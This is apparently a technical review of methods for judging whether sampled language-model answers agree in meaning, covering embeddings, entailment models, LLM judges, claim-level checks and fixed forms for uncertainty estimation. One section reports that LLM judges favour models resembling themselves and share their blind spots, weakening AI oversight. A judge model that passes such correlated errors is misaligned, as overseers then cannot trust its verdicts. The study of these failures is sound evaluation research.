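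The audit is small, with only ten pairs per cell, one annotator and one deployed system. A single AI model wrote the texts, which were mostly short software and clinical instructions. The second set of edits came from a separate session without access to the first set, but not from an independent person. The wide spread between encoders is therefore better established than any one encoder's exact score.

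Newer and larger encoders haven't clearly solved the problem. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to edit documents so that each supported the opposite of one of its original claims, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, the score that Qwen3-Embedding-8B gave the document for a search query typically changed by about 0.01. The encoder scored the original higher in 58% of these pairs, compared with 84% for BM25, an older method that matches words. One changed claim is a small part of a long document, though, so the same encoder may do better on two short answers.

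### How far repairs and training help

Frias tested three repairs on the two sets of edits. Switching to the encoder that had done best in the matched test gave balanced accuracies of 0.485 and 0.433. A formula that combined the cosine with word overlap reached 0.750 on the first set but only 0.533 on the second, although Frias had predicted that the formula would pass. The faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50 in the first set and between 0.06 and 0.79 in the second, so a correction based on overlap no longer worked. The third repair replaced the encoder with an entailment model, whose AUROC fell from 0.831 on the first set to 0.533 on the second.

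A more promising approach is to assume that the embedding contains the negation but cosine similarity gives it too little weight. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found this in encoders that match images with captions. Adding "not" shifted the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction across concepts, but the similarity score barely reflected the shift.

Cao uses this idea without retraining the encoder. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, that is, for each position in the list of numbers. From sets of three texts (a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation), Cao calculates how much each dimension *k* adds to the paraphrase's score minus the negation's score, and averages this over the training examples to get v̄ₖ. The dimension then gets the weight

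wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a v̄ⱼ)

where *a* sets how strongly the weighting favours dimensions that help. On average over eight encoders, this raised the share of cases in which the paraphrase beat the negation from 77% to 82%. On a harder test that mixes negations with antonyms, where guessing gets 33%, accuracy rose from 59% to 75% with 1,000 training examples from that test. But weights learned from simple negations raised it by only about two percentage points, so the training examples have to resemble the cases of interest.

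Truong and colleagues retrained an encoder instead. They had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences, then trained the encoder to place each sentence closer to its hedged versions ("I will probably go to school") and further from its negated ones. Training lowered the cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39, and raised the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" from 0.78 to 0.85.

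They also used NevIR, a benchmark in which two nearly identical documents differ by a negation and the encoder has to match each of two questions to the right document. The share of pairs with both questions matched correctly rose from 8% to 41%, compared with 25% for random guessing, but the encoder's score on general document search fell from 43.1 to 35.8. The method could also worsen one of the problems in Frias's audit, because an encoder that learns to treat "will" and "will probably" as close in meaning may become even less sensitive to a change from "must" to "should".

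This kind of training also doesn't reliably carry over to other forms of negation. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) trained models on NevIR and tested them on questions that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" They also did the reverse. Only a cross-encoder, which reads both texts together instead of embedding each separately, improved across the two. Truong and colleagues found a similar advantage for reading texts together. Llama-3-8B, a small general-purpose language model, got 74% on NevIR without special training when given the question and both documents in one prompt.

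### Testing an encoder with matched pairs

Encoders differ so much that anyone using one to judge agreement should test it on their own kind of text. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) describes a quick test that needs no labelled data. A program inserts "not" into some copies of a sentence and a harmless "a" or "the" into others, then compares each copy's embedding with the original's. A suitable encoder should place the copies with "not" further from the original. In the paper's tests, one encoder for Dutch separated the two kinds of copy almost completely, while the older FastText model placed the copies with "not" closer to the original than the copies with "a" or "the". The test covers only negation, and many of its sentences are ungrammatical because the words are inserted at random positions.

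A fuller test can follow Frias's design and takes perhaps a day of work:

1. Collect about 30 real answers from the intended use and write the four variants of each. The reversals should include the changes that matter there, such as negations, numbers, weakened obligations and missing conditions.
2. Before running the encoder, calculate the word overlap of each variant with its original. Rewrite until the two close variants of each answer have about the same overlap, and do the same for the two distant ones. Ask a second person to label every pair without seeing the intended label.
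3. Calculate the cosines and count how often the variant with the same meaning beats the opposite one, separately for close and distant wording. An encoder that guesses will win about 15 of 30 comparisons, and it will win 20 or more only about 5% of the time.
4. Count how often the distant restatement beats the close reversal. This is the hardest comparison, because wording and meaning pull in opposite directions.
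5. Apply the cutoff that the real system uses, and count the false merges and false splits.

The last two steps can change the verdict. Suppose the variants with the same meaning score 0.97 in close wording and 0.78 in distant wording, while those with the opposite meaning score 0.94 and 0.70. The encoder passes both comparisons in step 3 because the variant with the same meaning scores higher each time. But a cutoff of 0.8 would count the closely worded reversal as the same answer and the distantly worded restatement as a different one, and no other cutoff sorts all four correctly.

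If the encoder passes, someone else should write a second set of pairs, and the encoder should be tested on it with the same cutoff. The formula that scored 0.750 on Frias's first set would have passed many teams' own tests. Software makers may not have run such a test, since none of the four test suites Frias examined contained a pair with shared wording and opposite meanings.

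## How often do entailment models and language models group answers as people would?

Entailment models and language models process both answers together, so they can detect a one-word difference that barely changes an embedding. This helps only a little on short factual answers, where they agree with a person on about 85% of pairs, compared with 82% for embeddings with the best cutoff. Their advantage is clearer when two answers are close in meaning but not equivalent.

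### One person's groups compared with the software's

McCabe and colleagues compared several methods of grouping answers on POTATO, a set of 131 questions that each have more than one correct answer, like "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person grouped the answers by meaning. The table covers the questions for which that person found several meanings. The middle column is the share of answer pairs on which the method and the person agreed about whether the two answers belong together. Normalized mutual information (NMI) compares whole groupings, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

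| Method | Same decision as the person | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-4o-mini) | 84% | 0.72 |
| Entailment model (DeBERTa-v3) | 85% | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, cosine of at least 0.95 | 82% | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, cosine of at least 0.90 | 79% | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, cosine of at least 0.85 | 66% | 0.27 |

Embeddings did nearly as well as the other two methods with a cutoff of 0.95, but identifying that cutoff required a person's labels. A cutoff of 0.85 looks just as reasonable beforehand, and it produced groups that had little in common with the person's. The entailment model needs no cutoff because it picks the most likely of its three classes. McCabe and colleagues used it for the rest of their work because it did about as well as GPT-4o-mini and cost less.

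These percentages don't show whether the errors were false merges or false splits. The paper also gives figures for questions where the person found only one meaning. All answers to those questions match, so every error should be a false split. That would make the false-split rate 20% for GPT-4o-mini and 11% for the entailment model. These rates are uncertain, though, because some of the figures don't fit that reading. Lowering the embedding cutoff from 0.90 to 0.85 should only join more answers together, yet on these questions it reduced agreement with the person from 80% to 76%.

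### Medical terms with known synonyms

Medical terminologies list the synonyms of each concept, so they can be used to test judges without a person grouping answers by hand. Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, used three of them: ICD-11 for diseases, MeSH for the subjects of medical papers and MedDRA for side effects. A program drew 100 concepts and gave each of two imaginary annotators a random synonym for every concept. For some concepts, it then replaced the second annotator's synonym with a term for something else. Because the program set exactly how often the two annotators agreed, the true agreement could be compared with each judge's result. The program repeated this procedure 30 times.

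The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if their labels were paired at random.

When the program chose the replacement concepts at random, the best embedding, entailment and language models all came closer to the true κ than methods that compare spelling. The program then chose three harder kinds of replacement: neighbouring concepts in the terminology, broader concepts, and terms with similar spelling. Each kind considerably increased the embeddings' error, while the error of most other judges didn't change significantly. Wullschleger and colleagues suspect that embeddings fail here because they don't distinguish similarity from equivalence, and recommend using entailment and language models instead.

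Using κ makes the test with random replacements more forgiving than a self-consistency check would be. The formula can be rewritten as

κ = 1 − (1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)

which compares disagreement on the real pairs with disagreement on random pairs. A judge that wrongly merges 30% of all differing pairs lowers both kinds of disagreement by 30%, so κ stays the same. Self-consistency has no such correction, and the same judge would inflate it. κ is inflated only if the judge merges the real pairs more often than the random ones, as can happen when annotators disagree about closely related concepts. Wrong answers from a model that is sampled repeatedly may well be close to the right one, so the harder replacements are the more relevant test.

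Wullschleger and colleagues also tested the judges on real descriptions of 336 skin images and 109 chest X-rays. Both collections also include standard labels, and the paper treats agreement between those labels as the truth.

| Judge | Skin images (true κ 0.19) | Chest X-rays (true κ 0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, biomedical (PubMedBERT) | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Embeddings, general (Qwen3-0.6B) | 0.24 | 0.18 |
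| Entailment model, biomedical (PubMedBERT) | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Entailment model, general (mDeBERTa-v3) | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| MedGemma-4B, from its yes/no probabilities | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| MedGemma-4B, writing out a probability | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, from its yes/no probabilities | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, writing out a probability | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Whether a judge is an entailment model or a language model does little to predict its accuracy here. On the X-rays, the biomedical entailment model came fairly close to the truth, while the general one missed most of the agreement. How the judge was asked mattered as much. MedGemma, a small medical language model, reported far too little agreement on the X-rays when the software read its probabilities of "yes" and "no", and too much when MedGemma wrote out a probability as text. Seven of the eight estimates for the X-rays were too low. Because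 κ cancels out merges that are equally common everywhere, the most likely explanation is that the judges failed to recognize different descriptions of the same finding, though the standard labels may also leave out some of what the radiologists wrote.

The paper concludes that entailment models are the best compromise, partly because they are faster. On one graphics card, the entailment models compared 80 to 103 pairs of answers per second, and the language models compared 1 to 1.7. Comparing all 45 pairs among ten answers would take about half a second with an entailment model and roughly 27 to 46 seconds with one of these language models.

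### Groups that contain a right and a wrong answer

False merges are most harmful when they group a right answer with a wrong one. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) counted how often this happened. They fine-tuned five versions of Llama-3.1-8B, had them propose answers to 500 CoQA questions, and asked each version which answers were the same. They looked for "mixed" groups, in which one answer matched the reference answer and another didn't.

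| Two answers count as the same if | Groups per question | Questions with a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| their embeddings have a cosine of at least 0.5 | 1.46 | 66% |
| their embeddings have a cosine of at least 0.8 | 3.22 | 31% |
| all five versions say so | 2.83 | 38% |
| at least one version says so | 1.32 | 62% |

Most of these mixed groups may not be real errors. Manchingal and colleagues inspected 40 of the questions flagged under the all-five rule. In 31, a correct answer had failed to match the reference, such as "Five" where the reference was "5". Seven were genuine merges of answers that differed in how specific they were, such as "a friend of his" and "a man named Stephens", and two were too long to classify. Seven in 40 flagged questions suggests that about 7% of all the questions had a genuine merge, although the sample is so small that anything from 3% to 12% is plausible.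 The researchers didn't check the embeddings' groups this way, so it's unclear how much of the 66% and 31% is real.

The number of groups depended heavily on the rule for combining the five verdicts. On 250 TriviaQA questions with passages, Llama's answers formed 3.80 groups per question under the all-five rule. They formed 1.01 when one matching verdict was enough and chains of matches also counted. A check based on this lenient rule would have shown full agreement on almost every question.

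The results also varied by model. Under the all-five rule, Qwen2.5-7B's answers to CoQA questions formed 6.88 groups per question, compared with about 3 for Llama and for Gemma-2-9B, and mixed groups appeared on 19% of questions instead of 30%. Some of the difference may be because Qwen gave more varied answers, so it isn't clear that Qwen groups answers more strictly.

### Too strict or too lenient?

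Studies of grading give better evidence on the direction of errors. A grader with a reference answer does much the same job as an equivalence judge, since it decides whether two texts give the same answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering about statutes, a language model graded GPT-4o's answers against official ones and reached the same verdict as people in 88.3% of cases. Nearly all its errors were rejections of answers that people accepted, which made up 10.8% of cases, while it accepted answers that people rejected in 0.9%.

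Those percentages are shares of all the answers. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted 3% of those they considered incorrect. According to the study, it tended to reject answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific. GPT-5.4 made a similar mix of errors when it sorted the review items described earlier. With error rates of 15% and 3%, the formula for judged agreement gives about 0.41 when the true agreement is 0.47, so the check would raise too many flags but miss few real disagreements.

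Older judges often had the opposite bias. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that language models tended to mark an answer as correct when in doubt, and that small models did so more than large ones. Some accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a factual question. The judges were also better at spotting completely wrong answers than partly wrong ones. This is worrying for an equivalence judge because two samples from the same model often share most of their content.

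The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are reliably better judges. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare answers to questions about images. For each list of five answers, the model counted how many meant the same as a chosen one. Two people agreed on counts for 100 lists, half of them judged by Qwen2.5-7B and half by the ten times larger Qwen2.5-72B. The models' counts matched the people's exactly on 66% of lists and came within one on 91%.

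With five answers per list, a count that is off by one changes self-consistency by 0.2. On the remaining 9% of lists, the score was off by at least 0.4, which is a large error for a system that has to decide whether to accept an answer. The correlation with the human counts was about 0.80 for both models, so the larger one had no clear advantage. But 50 lists per model are too few to rule out a moderate difference, since a measured correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value between about 0.67 and 0.88.

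*Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports more favourable results. It compared 54 language models with human annotators on 1,994 items, and 27 of them agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (an average κ of 0.80). The small open model gpt-oss-20b was among the 27, with a κ of 0.77, close to GPT-4.5's 0.81. Human-level agreement is a reasonable standard for averages, but people also disagree with each other, and a model can match their overall rate of agreement while making its mistakes on the questions that matter most.

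### How much does one "not" count?

Unlike embeddings, language models don't tend to overlook negation, but they differ widely in how much weight they give it. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) took passages from Wikipedia and altered one sentence in each by inserting "not", replacing a name, or swapping "and" and "or". They then asked seven language models to rate the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100. They also varied the length of the passage, the position of the altered sentence and the relevance of the text around it.

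All seven models penalized negation most and the and/or swap least. But for single-sentence passages, the average score for a sentence and its negation ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap matters more in longer texts. When one sentence was negated in a passage of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored 16% that high. If a system with a cutoff of 90 switched from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it would go from flagging most of these changes to flagging almost none.

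Neither model is necessarily wrong, because two long passages that differ in one "not" really are similar. An equivalence judge has to answer a different question, and the wording of the prompt decides which question the model answers. Aksoy and colleagues tried four prompts with Gemma 4:

- The main prompt described what each range of scores means and gave credit for shared topics. Passages with a negated sentence averaged 81.
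- Without the descriptions of the score ranges, the average rose to 91.
- A rubric from a standard similarity test, which reserves the top level for "completely equivalent" texts, lowered it to 64. Yet Gemma still placed 75% of the pairs with an and/or swap at that top level.
- The fourth prompt had Gemma break each text into simple facts, which a program then compared. This sounds more objective, but Gemma extracted different facts from the same text each time, and identical texts averaged only 58.

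The surrounding text and the position of a change also affected its score. Unrelated text around the altered sentence raised the average score in 19 of 21 combinations of model and change, by up to 9.7 points. GPT-4o and Gemma scored a change up to 5 or 6 points lower when it came in the first half of the passage.

The study's negations always insert the word "not", so a model could correctly give a low score by reacting to that word without understanding the sentence. The study also asked for similarity ratings, while semantic entropy usually relies on entailment judgments. A model that rates a negated sentence 52 out of 100 for similarity to the original might still correctly say that neither implies the other. The results are therefore a strong reason to avoid similarity ratings with a fixed cutoff, but a weaker reason to distrust entailment prompts.

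### When the same model answers and judges

Letting the model that wrote the answers also compare them is convenient, but it can hide a confusion between two concepts that a separate judge might catch. Suppose a question asks what hangs from the ceiling of a cave, and a model answers "stalactites" seven times and "stalagmites" three times. If the model can distinguish the two but can't reliably identify which one hangs, it will put the answers in two groups and the check will show the disagreement. If it treats the words as synonyms, it will put all ten answers in one group and the check will show full agreement.

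Most of the evidence for such shared blind spots comes from models that grade answers without a reference. *No Free Labels* tested language models as graders on questions that included finance and accounting, such as how three methods of reporting ownership in a company differ. The study includes 1,200 responses labelled by people, according to OwnYourAI's summary of it, *Unpacking the Biases and Challenges of LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The models graded poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and they agreed much more closely with the human labels when given reference answers written by people.

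*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model as the judge of others, and its answers as the answer key. The judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family. It also rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour other models that resemble them. They measured resemblance with a formula of the same form as Cohen's kappa, but replaced pₒ with the average chance that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, and pₑ with the chance that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would do so. The score rises when two models share wrong answers as well as right ones, but not merely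 because both are accurate.

Nine judges then graded free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%, so the judge ranked the two in the wrong order.

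More generally, all nine judges tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them, among models of equal accuracy. The correlation between resemblance and score, after controlling for accuracy, was weaker for larger judges, ranging from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for three of the smaller judges.

This evidence probably overstates the problem for an equivalence judge, because a grader without a reference has to work out the answer itself, while telling two answers apart usually takes less knowledge. For example, anyone can see that 5 mg and 50 mg are different doses without knowing which is right. In *Beyond Case Law*, two people without specialist legal training were able to grade answers about statutes because they had the official answers and the relevant documents, and they agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.88).

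McCabe and colleagues' comparison is also somewhat reassuring, because GPT-4o-mini was judging its own answers and matched the human labels about as often as the separate entailment model did. But those answers were short and mostly about common knowledge, and the results don't show how well it judged its answers to questions it had got wrong, where a blind spot affecting both its answers and its judgments would appear.

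Some comparisons do require knowledge of the subject. Deciding whether "asthenia" and "fatigue" describe the same symptom requires knowing what asthenia is. A different judge helps only if it can make distinctions that the answering model can't, and a small entailment model may well be able to make fewer.

Using a large model from another company seems better, but Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Combining several versions of one model has a similar limit. Manchingal and colleagues point out that their five versions can't detect a mistake they all share.

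Someone who knows the subject could measure this risk directly by labeling whether pairs of answers to questions the model gets wrong mean the same thing, then comparing the model's false-merge rate on those pairs with the rates of other judges. If the model wrongly merges its own answers more often than the other judges do, a separate judge is worth the extra effort.

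## Can long, vague or partly overlapping answers hide a disagreement?

Two paragraphs can agree on the main point, differ on a condition, and each mention things the other leaves out. Whether they count as the same answer depends on what the person asking needs to know, and the equivalence judge usually has no way to determine that.

### Four kinds of partial agreement

Suppose a traveller asks whether a train ticket can be refunded. The railway refunds the fare only if the traveller cancels at least a day ahead. It pays within two weeks and keeps the booking fee. This example and the pairs of answers below are invented.

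| Kind of overlap | One sample | Another sample | What implies what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same headline, different conditions | Yes, but only if you cancel a day ahead | Yes, but only if you have a flexible ticket | Neither implies the other |
| Vague and precise | Yes, but only if you cancel in good time | Yes, but only if you cancel an hour ahead | The precise answer implies the vague one |
| A false detail added | Yes, but only if you cancel a day ahead | Yes, but only if you cancel a day ahead, and you get the booking fee back | The longer answer implies the shorter |
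| Different levels of detail | Yes, but only if you cancel a day ahead | Yes, but only if you cancel a day ahead, and the money arrives within two weeks | The longer answer implies the shorter |

A judge that requires entailment in both directions separates all four pairs. That is clearly right when the answers give different conditions, since someone with an ordinary ticket gets a refund under one answer and not under the other. But if the answers differ only in that one mentions the two weeks, and the traveller doesn't care about them, separating them is a false split.

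A language model told to ignore wording and detail would probably merge all four answers, because each begins with "Yes" and the rest can be treated as detail. The model would be deciding what the main point is and discarding everything else, rather than testing whether one answer implies another. An instruction to group drugs by class discards the choice of drug in much the same way.

A vague answer can also pull two contradictory answers into one group if the judge accepts one-way implication. "In good time" can do this with "an hour ahead" and "a day ahead", as "5 to 10 mg" did in the earlier dose example. If every sampled answer were "in good time", agreement would be perfect but the traveller would learn very little, which is one reason to be careful about rewarding models for agreement.

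The booking-fee pair and the two-weeks pair have the same logical form, a short answer and a longer one that adds a claim. The added claim is false in one pair and true in the other, but the texts don't show which. A judge that only compares texts therefore has to split both pairs or merge both.

Splits also become more common as answers get longer. If two samples each contain 20 details and have an independent 95% chance of matching on each one, they match on all 20 only 36% of the time. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between answer length and the number of answer groups for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The correlation appeared even though the model's answers were short, averaging about four words across the paper's five question sets. In the *SeSE* (2025) tests, about 30% of SQuAD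 questions produced six or more groups, while TriviaQA questions usually produced one or two.

If a strict judge puts each of ten answers in its own group, the entropy is at its maximum whatever the answers say. Ten descriptions of one fact then get the same score as ten different facts, so a strict judge can also hide a real disagreement, because it makes everything look like disagreement.

Pishehvar and colleagues asked a small model for the capital of Australia. Several samples named Canberra but added invented history, made-up statistics or the wrong region, and the entropy was near its maximum. The entailment model was arguably right to treat the samples as different, because they did disagree about those details, but the details weren't part of the question.

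### Comparing only what the question asks

Pishehvar and colleagues fixed the problem by extracting a short answer from each sample, either the final number or the last sentence, and comparing only that. The rule is crude because if a sample gives its answer first and a caveat last, the software compares the caveat instead of the answer.

Another option is to show the judge the question, as Kuhn and colleagues did. But when Pishehvar and colleagues put the question and each answer into a "Question: … Answer: …" template, their entailment model became less likely to detect that one answer implied another, even when the two were nearly identical. They attribute this to the difference between the template and the model's training text.

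Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, trained a judge to decide whether two answers are the same, after first testing the usual judges. Entailment models gave an average score of only 0.29 to 1,000 pairs containing a short and a long version of the same correct answer. An embedding model gave an average of 0.91 to 1,000 pairs whose answers differed in the key fact.

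To make training data, they sampled several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B and had a larger model mark them right or wrong against a reference. Each training example has two right answers, *a* and *p*, and a wrong answer to the same question, *n*. The encoder reads the question together with each answer, and training reduces the loss

max(0, cos(a, n) − cos(a, p) + 0.2)

which reaches zero once the two right answers are closer to each other than *a* is to the wrong one, by a margin of 0.2.

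With this judge, the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of model and dataset. Another agreement score, computed directly from the similarities, reached 0.759. Training the encoder without the question lowered that score only to 0.742, while using wrong answers from other questions in training lowered it to 0.705. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on wrong answers to the same question.

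The unusually low starting point makes the improvement look larger. On TriviaQA, ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.577 in these tests, but 0.828 with a different model in Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*.

The training also treats all right answers to a question as having the same meaning, so if the grader accepts both "Yes" and "Yes, but only if you cancel a day ahead", the encoder learns to treat them as equal. The training never compares two wrong answers. Hoche and colleagues show that the encoder recognizes two phrasings of the same mistake (that Madrid is the capital of France), but they don't show that it separates two different mistakes, which a guessing model produces. The higher AUROC suggests that it often does separate them.

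Tong and colleagues combined off-the-shelf judges. Their software first merges identical answers, then merges answers with a cosine similarity above 0.92, and uses an entailment model for the rest. In strict mode, the entailment step averages the implication scores for the two directions and requires that neither answer contradict the other. The loose mode takes the higher of the two scores, so it would merge every refund pair except the one with different conditions. For Llama3-8B, this grouping method raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.828 to 0.870 on TriviaQA, and from 0.614 to 0.730 on SQuAD when the model could see the passage.

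These benchmarks mostly check whether an answer contains one short fact. A judge that ignores conditions scores almost as well on such a test as one that considers them, so the gains are weak evidence that these judges are suitable for questions like the traveller's.

### Checking one claim at a time

A whole answer is often too coarse a unit for judging correctness, and a single token is too small to mean anything, as Liang and colleagues point out. Many methods for long answers therefore work with claims:

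1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact.
2. An entailment model estimates, for each claim, the probability that each of the other samples implies it.
3. The claim's score is the average of these probabilities.
4. The software flags or removes claims with low scores, or averages the scores to rate the whole answer.

Suppose nine of ten other samples mention the one-day deadline and none mentions a refund of the booking fee. The deadline then scores about 0.9 and the refund about 0. The check shows agreement on the main point and separates out the doubtful addition, which comparing whole answers could not do.

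*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* tested this on biographies and on facts from science and geography, written by five models. The AUROC for spotting false claims was 0.67 to 0.79, and more complicated methods did about the same or worse. Scoring whole sentences the same way gave 0.57 to 0.72. For entire biographies, the average claim score correlated with the share of correct claims at 0.56 to 0.73, compared with 0.31 to 0.47 for semantic entropy on the whole text. These correlations were generally weaker on the science and geography questions.

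Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims from one model's biographies raised their accuracy from 72% to about 90%, but it also removed many true claims. Of every 100 claims, 72 were true before filtering, and about 45 of the 50 that remained were true, so the filter removed about 27 true claims and 23 false ones.

Many of those true claims may have been details that other samples didn't mention. A claim that only one sample makes scores near zero whether it is invented or just obscure. The study also tried penalizing a claim only if other samples contradicted it. This rule did worse in all ten combinations of model and dataset, so a claim's absence from the other samples is evidence against it on average, but isn't enough to determine whether a particular claim is false.

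The method also has trouble with conditions. If the splitting step turns "Yes, but only if you cancel a day ahead" into "refunds are possible" and "you must cancel a day ahead", every sample supports the first claim, including those that say a refund requires a flexible ticket. The splitting step has to keep each condition attached to what it limits. If the answer shown to the traveller leaves out a condition that most other samples include, the method has no claim about that condition to check. Pooling the claims from all samples could reveal the omission, but this requires splitting every sample, and in the study the pool was about three times as large as the list from one answer.

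Samples can also agree on a false claim because each makes the same early mistake and then stays consistent with it. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, describe a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then wrote a whole biography to match. Other samples contained much the same account, but the model gave inconsistent answers when asked about the profession alone.

Their method therefore turns each claim into up to three short questions, asks them in a fresh session, and lowers the claim's confidence score if the answers contradict it or the claims before it. This raised the average AUROC across six models from 0.833 to 0.864 on biographies and from 0.723 to 0.740 on a set of mixed topics. The gain is modest given the extra computation, since GPT-4o had to produce about 133 short answers for every long one.

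Re-asking is a poor substitute for comparing claims with the other samples. On its own, it had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.65 in the fine-grained study. One reason is that a single claim often makes a poor question. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the answers can differ and all be correct.

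False claims that build on earlier ones are also harder to detect. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured the semantic entropy of false claims made by four small Qwen3 models. It was 28% to 34% lower for claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. Claims that followed another false one were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858).

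### Grading similarity instead of forming groups

Nguyen and colleagues avoid the yes-or-no decision altogether. They give every pair of answers a similarity *f* and compute

U = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

where *n* is the number of samples and τ sets how much the closest answers dominate. The inner sum adds up how near one answer is to all of them, itself included. The outer sum averages over the answers, and the minus sign makes a higher score mean more uncertainty. Discrete semantic entropy is a special case, in which similarity has one fixed value within a group and none between groups.

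If a strict judge puts ten answers in ten groups, their entropy is 2.30. With τ = 1, the graded score U is −3.12 if every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.8, and −2.62 if every pair has a similarity of 0.2. U can therefore distinguish near-agreement from scatter where entropy can't.

The average AUROC over five sets of questions was 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B, up from 0.79 with discrete semantic entropy, and 0.84 for Phi-3-mini, up from 0.80. For four other models, it rose by 0.01 or 0.02.

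However, the similarity in these tests was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest run of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. "The recommended daily dose is 5 mg" and the same sentence with "50 mg" share six of seven words, for a similarity of 0.86. If six samples say 5 mg and four say 50 mg, U is −3.24, almost the same as the −3.30 for ten identical answers. If all ten say 5 mg but are worded so differently that each pair has a similarity of 0.5, U is −2.87. The paraphrases would therefore be scored as much more doubtful than the tenfold disagreement about the dose.

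A better similarity measure could reduce this problem, but when Nguyen and colleagues tried embeddings and an entailment model on summaries and translations, word overlap did as well or better. They didn't test answers of several sentences. The method also forms no groups, so it doesn't identify a most common answer that a system could return.

### When different answers are all good

So far we have treated disagreement as a warning, which makes sense only if the question has one right answer. In *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) gave the example "What is a date?" A model that answers "a fruit", "a day in the calendar" and "a romantic meeting" hasn't made a mistake, but its semantic entropy is high.

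One proposal is to measure the share of samples that another model judges to be adequate answers, instead of how much the samples agree. The tests used 10 samples per question from OPT models, which were already old at the time. For 50 ambiguous questions about given passages, people did both the grouping and the judging of adequacy. The share of adequate answers still predicted correctness much better than semantic entropy did, so more accurate grouping wouldn't have solved the problem.

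The comparison may be somewhat unfair to semantic entropy, because its score was divided by the logarithm of the number of groups. An even split between two answers then scores as badly as ten separate answers. More importantly, judging whether an answer is adequate is a different task from comparing answers. The judge can look up the answer when a question is about a passage, but it has to rely on its training for general knowledge questions, where the method amounts to getting a second model's judgment. The judge for the passage questions was also a newer model than the ones it judged. A judge might do less well if it had the same gaps in knowledge as the model it was judging.

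Later work hasn't removed the difficulty. Hoche and colleagues still build their training data on one right meaning per question, and the Katherine Ryan example shows that the same problem occurs with single claims. Ilia and Aziz suggest using both measures. When answers vary, the question is probably open if most of them are adequate, and the model probably doesn't know if few are. Asking a narrower question is often simpler. "Name a continent" has seven good answers under the usual count, while "Which continent is the largest?" has one.

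### Asking for a fixed form

Having the model fill in a form removes much of the difficulty. The form for the train ticket could have four fields: refund possible (yes or no), latest cancellation (hours before departure), ticket types covered (from a list), and booking fee refunded (yes or no). A few lines of code can compare these fields. "A day ahead" becomes 24 and "an hour ahead" becomes 1, a requirement for a flexible ticket goes in its own field, and the claim about the booking fee no longer affects agreement on the deadline.

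The form also makes vague answers harder to give. A model can't write "in good time" in a field for hours. If it has to guess the deadline, its guesses will often vary between samples, and the check can detect that variation. Each field should also allow "not stated", which the software should treat as a separate answer. If a blank field matched anything, vague answers would again be counted as agreeing.

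It's better to report agreement for each field than for the form as a whole. Suppose nine of ten samples agree on each of the four fields, but a different sample is the exception each time. Only six of the ten forms are identical, although no single field is in much doubt.

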